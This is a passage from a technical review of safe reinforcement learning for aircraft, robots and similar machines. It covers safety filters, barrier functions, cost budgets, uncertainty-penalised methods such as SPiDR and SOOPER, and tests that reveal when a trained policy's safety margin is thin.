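The filter also has to act early enough. In the Spaceship task, where the corridor is 1 unit wide, Dalal and colleagues started corrections 0.05 units from the walls because a ship can't stop at once. If the thrusters can slow the ship by 1 unit per second squared, 0.05 units is enough only at speeds below about 0.32 units per second. At twice that speed, the ship needs 0.2 units. A one-step model doesn't predict that far ahead, so the designer has to choose the distance for the fastest approach that could occur.

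Sometimes no available action is safe. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a system with limited actuators may meet its safety limits now but be unable to keep meeting them. A car 5 metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but at 100 km/h it will. The tokamak policy that had already cut its beam power to the lower bound was in a similar position. One remedy is to keep the system in states from which a backup policy can still bring it to safety. Filters built this way tend to be overcautious, because they rule out any state the backup policy can't handle, even if a better policy could. Rabiee and Safari therefore train an additional backup policy to enlarge the permitted region, and demonstrate it on a simulated pendulum.

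*FAITH* (2026) replaces the exact correction with a neural network, which is faster for machines with many actuators. Training penalises the network for changing the proposed action and, much more heavily, for breaking a learned safety condition with an added margin δ. The network therefore still returns an action when none meets the condition. The safety guarantee holds only up to the networks' learning errors.

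### Policies trained behind a filter

On the task with a reward of m per step, a filter set to 14.5 degrees keeps the aircraft at 14.5, but the reward still favours a larger angle. The policy may keep proposing 16 degrees and rely on the filter to correct it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier studies in which policies that did not account for their filter kept triggering it, and the commands oscillated.

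In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how much a policy can come to depend on its filter. Their simulated agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter is a control barrier function, which limits the speed of approach to α times the remaining distance, so the agent can get very close, but only slowly. With α = 2 per second, an agent half a metre from an obstacle may approach at up to 1 m/s, and from 0.1 m away at up to 0.2 m/s.

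They also tried a reward term that subtracts points whenever the policy proposes an action the filter would correct. The points lost grow with the size of the correction. If the robot at 0.1 m proposes 1 m/s towards the obstacle, it loses about 172 points, while a full step of progress towards the goal earns at most 20. Each policy then flew through 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
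|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without any protection. The filter had corrected its unsafe proposals without reducing its reward, so training did not discourage them. Adding the penalty fixed most of this. Under random disturbances to the motion, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty dropped only to 91.7% without its filter, while the one trained with the penalty alone dropped to 87.6%.

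Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the penalty, and ran it without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed 30 cm steps on which the robot caught its feet under an ordinary policy. The penalty still doesn't produce a reserve, because it depends on the speed of approach, so a robot standing still a centimetre from an obstacle isn't penalised.

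Two papers make different but probably compatible claims about how filtering affects learning. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, argue that correcting actions after the policy has chosen them undermines the proofs that the learning algorithm converges. Their policy samples only from safe actions, which restores the proofs but requires knowing the set of safe actions in every state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* claims that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. The first claim concerns whether a given algorithm will find the best filtered policy, while the second concerns how good that policy is.

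### Extra cost where the models disagree

A fixed reserve is the same size whether or not the simulator is accurate. As and colleagues, who proved the bound on real cost discussed earlier, adjust it to the simulator's uncertainty. At each training step, their method SPiDR predicts the next state with several simulators that have different randomised parameters. It then adds the variance of the predictions to the cost:

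training cost = cost + λ × variance.

Suppose four simulators predict an angle of attack of 9.9, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.1 degrees after a gentle command, and 13, 13, 15 and 15 after a hard one. The variances are 0.01 and 1, so the hard command uses a hundred times as much extra budget. The agent can still choose the hard command, but it has to use less of the budget elsewhere.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, so this limit already had a safety margin. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. The SPiDR policies stayed within it, in five trials on the car and ten on the robot. With RAMU, a rival method, at its default settings, the Go1 followed its commands in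 only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without falling.

SPiDR sacrificed little performance on these machines. On the Go1, its reward fell about as much between simulation and reality as the reward from ordinary randomisation did. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the ordinary policy drove too fast and overshot its target. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a value of λ that kept every test within budget did reduce the reward. In a related task, the simulators' predictions differ most when the pole is nearly upright, which is where the agent has to keep it, and this may explain the reduction. SPiDR needs only modest extra computation. Eight simulators per step were enough in the tests, and a policy that worked from camera images took 33 minutes to train instead of 30.

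Simply randomising the simulator more widely didn't work as well. When As and colleagues widened the range of the simulated car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still broke its constraint. A wider range brings more bad outcomes into the average, but the good ones can cancel them out.

In one test, SPiDR met the constraint even though all its training simulators shared an error. The test simulator for the race car modelled tyre forces and the training simulators did not, and no other method met the constraint. The training simulators probably disagreed widely about throttle in the same fast manoeuvres where tyres matter. Similar disagreement might have helped the small interception aircraft. If its simulators varied the slope of the lift line from 2.0 to 3.8, their lift coefficients would differ by about 0.3 at 10 degrees and 0.8 at 25. The extra cost would grow with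 the angle even though none of the simulators included a stall. This benefit depends on which parameters the designer happens to vary.

As and colleagues choose λ partly on the real machine. They start with a large value and lower it until the measured cost closely matches the budget. This recovers performance but deliberately uses up the reserve, so it is safe only if the budget already allows for conditions the tests didn't include.

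*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar extra cost for an agent that keeps learning on the real machine. Its method, SOOPER, measures disagreement between neural networks fitted to the machine's own data instead of between randomised simulators. It also needs a cautious policy that is already safe. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 15 so far, the agent may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 8, but not one with 11.

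The agent practises inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point. The loss from termination therefore reflects the reward given up by switching to the cautious policy, so the designer doesn't have to guess a penalty such as −1,000.

In five training runs on a real race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy it started from and stayed within its cost budget throughout. It also met the constraints in all five simulated tasks with altered physics, which none of the three competing methods did. Its drawback appears early in training, when the cautious policy often takes over and drives a longer route. As data accumulate, the networks' predictions differ less, so the extra cost shrinks and the agent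 can use more of the budget.

The theory behind SOOPER assumes that the best policy has a cost strictly below the budget. This excludes the problems covered by the boundary theorem, where every best policy uses the whole budget, although a policy with a slightly lower cost may earn almost as much reward. Wendl and colleagues also write that keeping cost separate from reward prevents reward hacking. This is true only for harms that the cost measures, and only for the part of that cost above the budget.

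### The designs side by side

The table places the main cases by the design that did most of the work. Many of them combine several designs.

| Design | Where the agent settles | What the designer must know | Characteristic failure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination only | Just inside the limit, unless another behaviour earns more | The true limit | No margin, and a weak signal early in training | Small aircraft's first design; jet trainer's −2 g cutoff; quadrotor thresholds |
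| Penalty beyond the limit | At the limit or slightly over it | How much the task gains from a violation | Small violations pay | F-16 load factor and pitch rate |
| Penalty from a warning threshold | Between the threshold and the limit | How much the task gains from each unit of margin | A weak or flat penalty lets the agent use up the reserve | Small aircraft's final design; F-16 angle of attack; drone's altitude penalty; DIII-D tearability threshold; TCV coil currents near zero |
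| Barrier | A distance below the limit set by μ | The true limit and the value of margin | Keeps its distance from the wrong limit | No exact case; the EAST reward for unused coil current is closest |
| Cost budget | At the budget, on average | The acceptable cost, after an allowance for error | Rare episodes with very high cost; real cost above simulated cost | Navigation and speed-limit tasks |
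| Filter | At the filter's limit | A good local model, and that a safe action exists | Model error, late correction or exhausted actuators | F-16 flight tests at 4 g; Ball and Spaceship |
| Pessimistic cost | Inside the budget, with more reserve where models disagree | A realistic range of models | An error that all the models share | SPiDR and SOOPER; close relative: the F-16 penalty on prediction uncertainty |

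The tearability threshold fits its row only loosely, because the agent stays just below it instead of exceeding it. Tightening the limit, as the researchers did for the robotic grippers, works with any of these designs.

### Checks that expose a thin margin

In the noise-free task, agents at 12, 13, 14 and 14.99 degrees all have zero violations, and the one at 14.99 earns the highest reward before penalties. The simplest check is to log the margin separately from the reward, by recording the smallest distance to the limit in each episode and the share of time spent within, say, one degree of it. The simulator can record both even if the policy never observes the angle, but measuring them on the real aircraft requires an angle-of-attack sensor.

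The designer can also lower the limit in the evaluation without changing the policy. At a limit of 13.5 degrees, the agents at 12 and 13 still pass, but the other two fail. A policy's real margin is how far the limit can drop before the policy starts to fail, and the designer can compare this margin with the uncertainty in the limit.

Retraining with a different limit shows whether the agent is pressing against it. If the designer moves the cutoff from 15 to 14 and the agent moves from 14.99 to 13.99, the limit alone is holding it back. An agent held at 12 by a steep penalty wouldn't move. The jet trainer in a steep climb probably wouldn't either if its cutoff moved from −2 g to −1 g, because its fastest recovery uses positive g.

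The designer can also alter the simulator, for example by making the gusts stronger than in training. In tests by As and colleagues, policies faced a parameter that had never varied in training, or physics that the training simulator lacked. For the small aircraft, the obvious test is a simulator in which lift falls beyond 15 degrees. A policy with a real margin should fly almost the same way there as in training.

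The useful things to record about a filter are how often it intervenes and by how much. Dalal and colleagues coloured the ball and the spaceship in their tasks a deeper red as the correction grew. In the corridor task, the red appeared less often as the agent learned to avoid the walls. Yang and colleagues ran the policy in simulation with the filter off, which shows how much the policy depends on the correction.

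These checks can be run before the first real flight, but an altered simulator tests only for errors that somebody thought to put in.
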